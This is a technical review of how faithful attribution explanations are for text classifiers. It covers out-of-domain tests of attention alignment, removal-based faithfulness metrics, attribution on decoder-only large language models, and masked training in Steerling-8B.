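Li and colleagues also trained FRESH classifiers on the words REGEX highlighted and tested them out of domain. F1 improved in all 12 pairs with DeepLIFT and in ten with scaled attention. Some gains were far larger than any on text from the training domain. Scaled attention's F1 rose from 59.3 to 82.0 for classifiers trained on Yelp and tested on SST, and DeepLIFT's rose from 64.0 to 81.1 for those trained on SST and tested on IMDB. Differences in set-up may account for part of these gains if Li and colleagues took the baseline figures from the earlier study.

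Raw attention got worse in nine of the 12 pairs. For models trained on Yelp, attention's F1 fell from 90.4 to 87.1 on Yelp itself but from 64.5 to 51.5 on IMDB, which is close to guessing. REGEX aligns attention only on the training texts, so the alignment may not hold on other texts. For models trained on SST, however, attention's F1 on IMDB rose from 52.6 to 65.3, so poor transfer of the alignment cannot be the whole explanation.

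### Scores depend on the text as well as the model

An out-of-domain test can show whether a gain on a faithfulness measure transfers, but not whether the measure is valid. If REGEX's higher scores on film reviews came partly from the model relying on fewer words, the model could also rely on fewer words in restaurant reviews, and its scores would rise there too.

Comparing two domains is also difficult because the best and worst possible scores vary from text to text. Suppose a linear classifier counts words of praise and has a perfect explanation. One text is a 20-word sentence with two words of praise, and the other is a 250-word review with 50. The table shows comprehensiveness for the rationale lengths that Chrysostomou and Aletras used, assuming each rationale contains at least one word.

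| Text | Top 2% | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 50% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words, 2 of praise | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 250 words, 50 of praise | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Both rows have the same model and explanation quality. Random attribution would average about 0.21 on either text, so subtracting its score would not remove the difference. This matters for the transfers between SST and IMDB, whose texts average 17 and 247 tokens.

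The way words are removed can also affect faithfulness estimates differently for different kinds of text. *ICE* (2026) compared two removal methods and found that deletion gave higher estimates than the other method on short film-review sentences, but lower estimates on long reviews for most models.

Comparing REGEX with the plain model on the same new texts avoids the differences between texts, but the limits on the scores still differ between the two models. The bounds used earlier to show that DeepLIFT had moved closer to the best possible score do not establish whether explanations improved for any of the six film and restaurant pairs, but they do show an improvement on both measures for the model trained on pantry reviews and tested on instrument reviews.

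### Recent attempts to make explanations transfer

Newer work has tested transfer for other kinds of explanation. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained a language model to name the word that most affected its prediction, using occlusion to choose the target word. They counted an explanation as faithful if blanking out the named word changed the prediction. After training on the sentiment of tweets, the share of faithful explanations rose by 11.5 percentage points on tweets and by less on new tasks (7.2 on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news topics). When the model had to rewrite the text instead of naming a word, the gains did not transfer reliably.

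One can also adapt the explanation method to the new domain without changing the model. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) does this for explanations that describe a network's internal activity as a combination of learned features. In a test with GPT-2, the full method reduced the faithfulness gap under distribution shift from 7.63 to 1.59 and raised a comprehensiveness score to 0.96. The first step alone closed the gap completely, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44. A small gap between domains therefore doesn't show that explanations are faithful, because they can be equally poor in both.

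## Do the findings carry over to large language models?

Nearly all the evidence on robust training and attention alignment comes from encoders such as BERT, which read a whole text at once and give each class its own output. The largest text model in the robustness experiments appears to be RoBERTa-large, with about 355 million weights. Many developers now classify text by prompting a decoder-only model such as Llama, which differs from these encoders in several ways that matter for attribution. It has billions of weights, reads from left to right and predicts the next token.

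### Classifying by generating a label

To classify a review this way, a developer gives the model an instruction and the review, and the model continues the text with a label. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, prompted Llama and Mistral models to answer with only "Positive" or "Negative". For Llama, they also appended the markers that open the model's reply, because it might not have answered in that format without them.

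A large language model divides probability among all the tokens in its vocabulary, not just the labels. Suppose a model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.90, "Negative" 0.05 and all other tokens 0.05. Deleting a few words changes these to 0.45, 0.025 and 0.525, because the model is now more likely to start with a remark about the garbled text. Comprehensiveness is then 0.45, even though "Positive" is still 18 times as likely as "Negative". If the probability of "Positive" is divided by the total for the two labels, it is 0.947 both before and after the deletion, and comprehensiveness is zero.

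A label can also span several tokens. If the tokenizer splits "contradiction" into "contra" and "diction", its log-probability is

$$\log p(\text{contra} \mid x) + \log p(\text{diction} \mid x, \text{contra}).$$

The second piece is almost certain once the model has produced the first. An explanation of the second piece alone would therefore attribute most of the prediction to "contra" and very little to the text.

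Two further differences affect the tests. The instruction is part of the input, so its words can receive attribution scores and its wording can change the explanation. Decoder-only models also normally have no mask token, so a tester has no familiar way to mark a word as missing.

### What an attribution score has to specify

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that a score for a generative model has no fixed meaning until one specifies five things:

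- the quantity to explain, such as the label's logit, probability or log-probability
- what stays fixed, such as text the model has already generated
- the output to explain, such as one token or the whole answer
- how the model generates, for instance from left to right or by filling in masks
- which tokens can receive a score.

Nguyen tested several of these choices with integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, using 120 factual questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. When every earlier token could receive a score, the model's own generated tokens got 29% of the total, the question 25%, the system prompt 10% and the chat template's formatting tokens 36%. Someone who wanted to know which part of the question mattered could easily misread those scores. Holding the generated tokens fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.63 and shared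 only 56% of their top five tokens.

Generated text complicates attribution when a model writes out its reasoning before the label, because the reasoning becomes part of the input from which it predicts the label. A classifier that answers with one token avoids this problem.

The choice of which quantity to explain mattered as much. Rankings for the probability and the log-probability of the same token correlated at only 0.47. The plain gradient would give the same ranking for both, as it did for the two outputs in the planted-shortcut tests.

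Integrated gradients also has a problem on OLMoE that it does not have on BERT. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. As integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the router switches abruptly between sub-networks, and the gradient does not capture these switches. With 200 points along the path, the sum of the scores typically differed from the actual change in output by 47%, or by 17% when Nguyen kept the router's choices fixed. Both gaps are well above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues usually stayed within. The rankings were still useful, beating random ones on 91% of the target tokens in a deletion test.

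### Different ways of removing words give different verdicts

*ICE* tests attention and gradient scores on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, released between 2019 and 2025. The test keeps the top 20% of tokens and either deletes the rest or replaces them with tokens from other texts, excluding words that indicate a label. It calculates normalised sufficiency without limiting it to between 0 and 1. An explanation's win rate is the share of 50 random token sets of the same size that it beats. The table shows some of attention's win rates, in per cent.

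| Model and texts | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B), sentence pairs | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), sentence pairs | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek (7B), film-review sentences | 62.2 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), long film reviews | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), long film reviews | 71.3 | 91.8 |

Changing the removal method moved attention's win rate across the paper's 55% threshold for positive evidence in five of 28 cases. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, the gradient's win rate hardly changed (83.7% and 83.4%), so attention and the gradient look equally good under deletion but very different under replacement.

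With deletion, 18 of 56 win rates were below 50%, 14 of them for the gradient. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the gradient on Llama 3.1 chose "a" and lost to every random set. Not all 18 are clear failures. The published confidence intervals extend up to 5.5 points either side, and only nine of the 18 win rates are more than 5.5 points below 50%. Ties also count as losses, which lowers the win rate. If a text has five tokens and the test keeps one, a random choice matches the explanation one time in five, so even a random explanation would be expected to win only 40% of the time.

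Ties may also explain why attention's win rate on film-review sentences fell when the researchers masked words in GPT-2's input instead of deleting them. The rate was 59.8% with deletion, 12.9% with an "unknown" token and 13.4% with padding. The researchers attribute the drop to degenerate outputs. If the model gives nearly the same output whichever words are left unmasked, most comparisons end in a tie, and the win rate falls sharply even though the explanation is no worse than random.

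Prompt wording also mattered. Across five prompts for the same task, attention's win rate on GPT-2 ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. But GPT-2 was right only 52% of the time with the prompt that gave 72.7%, so the explanations for that prompt are largely explanations of guesses. The paper also reports both 15.8% and 49.0% for what seems to be the same test of GPT-2 on French reviews, so its individual figures should be treated with caution.

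None of this shows that attributions work better on small encoders. *ICE* found that for 17 of 20 combinations of method and dataset on BERT, the attributions did not beat random ones by a statistically significant margin on any text. But the test was weak, because with 500 texts and 100 random sets, no text can count as significant after correction for multiple tests unless the attributions beat every random set on about 50 texts.

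Win rates could help with comparisons before and after retraining, because a model could not raise a perfect explanation's win rate much just by relying on fewer words. In the earlier example of a 100-word review, a perfect explanation got a better sufficiency score when the model relied on five words than when it relied on 20. The explanation's win rate would be close to 100% in both cases, because a random fifth of the words almost never includes all the important ones.

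### How many words does each explanation keep?

Soft removal has a different bias, which favours methods that give high scores to everything. In the version Huang and Chan examined, the sufficiency test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, so these methods keep more of the text. On long film reviews with Llama 3.1 (8B), random scores kept 80 words on average, the plain gradient 21, integrated gradients 18 and attention 17. Random scores then beat all three methods on soft sufficiency, with 0.132 against 0.089 for integrated gradients.

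Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

Scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, for example, keep 37% of the words on average. Taking square roots ($\alpha = 0.5$) gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 53% on average without changing the order of importance. Huang and Chan test each method at 19 values of $\pi$, from 0.05 to 0.95, and measure the area under the resulting curve.

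After this correction, every real method beat random scores on average sufficiency, both for the two smaller models and for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The comprehensiveness results were much less convincing. On film-review sentences, random scores beat seven of the eight real methods with one of the smaller models and all eight with the other. With the 70-billion-weight model, DeepLIFT, input times gradient and integrated gradients all scored below random on average. The integrated gradients calculation used only 16 points, which may have been too few.

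Huang and Chan also propose Grad-ELLM, a method that combines gradients with attention, and it had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models. However, they used these same measures to choose its number of layers for each dataset and model. For one of the smaller models, its lead depends entirely on BoolQ, because the values there are large enough to dominate the average. Without BoolQ, it scores worse than attention, DeepLIFT and value zeroing, a method related to occlusion.

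The same bias could affect a comparison between a plain model and a robust one. If robust training spread the scores more evenly, soft removal would keep more words and sufficiency could rise, even if the ranking was no more accurate.

### Robust training has not been tested at this scale

None of these studies or the earlier ones on robust training applies a gradient penalty or adversarial training to a large language model and then measures the faithfulness of its attributions. They therefore provide no direct evidence on whether the gains on BERT would carry over.

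Memory use is one likely obstacle. Training every weight with the widely used Adam optimiser takes about 16 bytes per weight, which is under 2 GB for BERT and 128 GB for a model with 8 billion weights, excluding the values the model computes from the text. A gradient penalty needs more memory because the computer must also store the steps of the first backward pass to differentiate through them. Some fast attention software also doesn't support second derivatives, which the penalty requires.

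One can avoid the second derivatives with an approximation. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the embeddings and $h$ is a small number, then

$$\nabla_\theta \lVert g \rVert^2 \approx \frac{2}{h}\Big[\nabla_\theta L(e + h g) - \nabla_\theta L(e)\Big].$$

Approximating the gradient penalty with a finite difference needs only one extra forward and backward pass, on embeddings shifted in the direction that raises the loss fastest. But large models usually train with 16-bit numbers, and rounding errors could be larger than the small difference this method relies on. Adversarial training on embeddings needs no second derivatives, but its repeated attack steps would take a lot of compute on a model this large.

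Anyone who tried this would also have to decide whether the penalty covers the instruction. If it does, training discourages the model from responding to what the developer asked. If it covers only the review, the model can still be very sensitive to the prompt's wording, and its explanations may be too.

### Training on masked text from the start

Madsen and colleagues take a different approach with Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. During training, they divide each text into blocks, draw a masking rate between 0 and 1 for each block, and replace tokens with a mask token at that rate. The model learns to predict the originals from the rest of the block and all earlier blocks. Because it sees masked text throughout its training on about 1.35 trillion tokens, masked words are familiar inputs, as the validity condition in their definition of faithfulness requires. They report average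 benchmark results within about 10% of those of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing, although Steerling-8B also has other interpretability features.

Masked training and robustness training address different problems. A gradient penalty makes the model respond less to small input changes near each text, whereas masked training teaches it to predict when a word is absent, and that prediction can be very different from the one for the full text. In a linear classifier with large weights, input times gradient is already exact, so shrinking the weights would make the scores smaller but no more faithful. Madsen and colleagues note that a gradient can approximate the effect of removing a word only if the model is roughly linear over a change that large, which standard training does not encourage. Robustness training might make the model more linear, but a small gradient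 doesn't guarantee this, and masked training doesn't make the model linear either.

Training a model on masked inputs also doesn't guarantee that every score is faithful. Madsen and colleagues define a token's score as the effect of masking it, but Steerling-8B calculates its scores with integrated gradients, starting from the mask token's embedding. The two methods can disagree, as in the earlier example of a review that contains both "superb" and "wonderful". During training, each position holds either the mask or a real token, never a blend of the two, so the model was not trained on the intermediate states along the path from mask to word, although its developers say it was.

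Nguyen, who also works at Guide Labs, checked whether integrated-gradients scores on Steerling-8B add up to the change in the model's output. The gap between the two fell from 26% with 128 integration points to 18% with 256. The test used an embedding of zeros as the baseline, so it does not show how well the method works from the mask token, which the training was meant to make meaningful.
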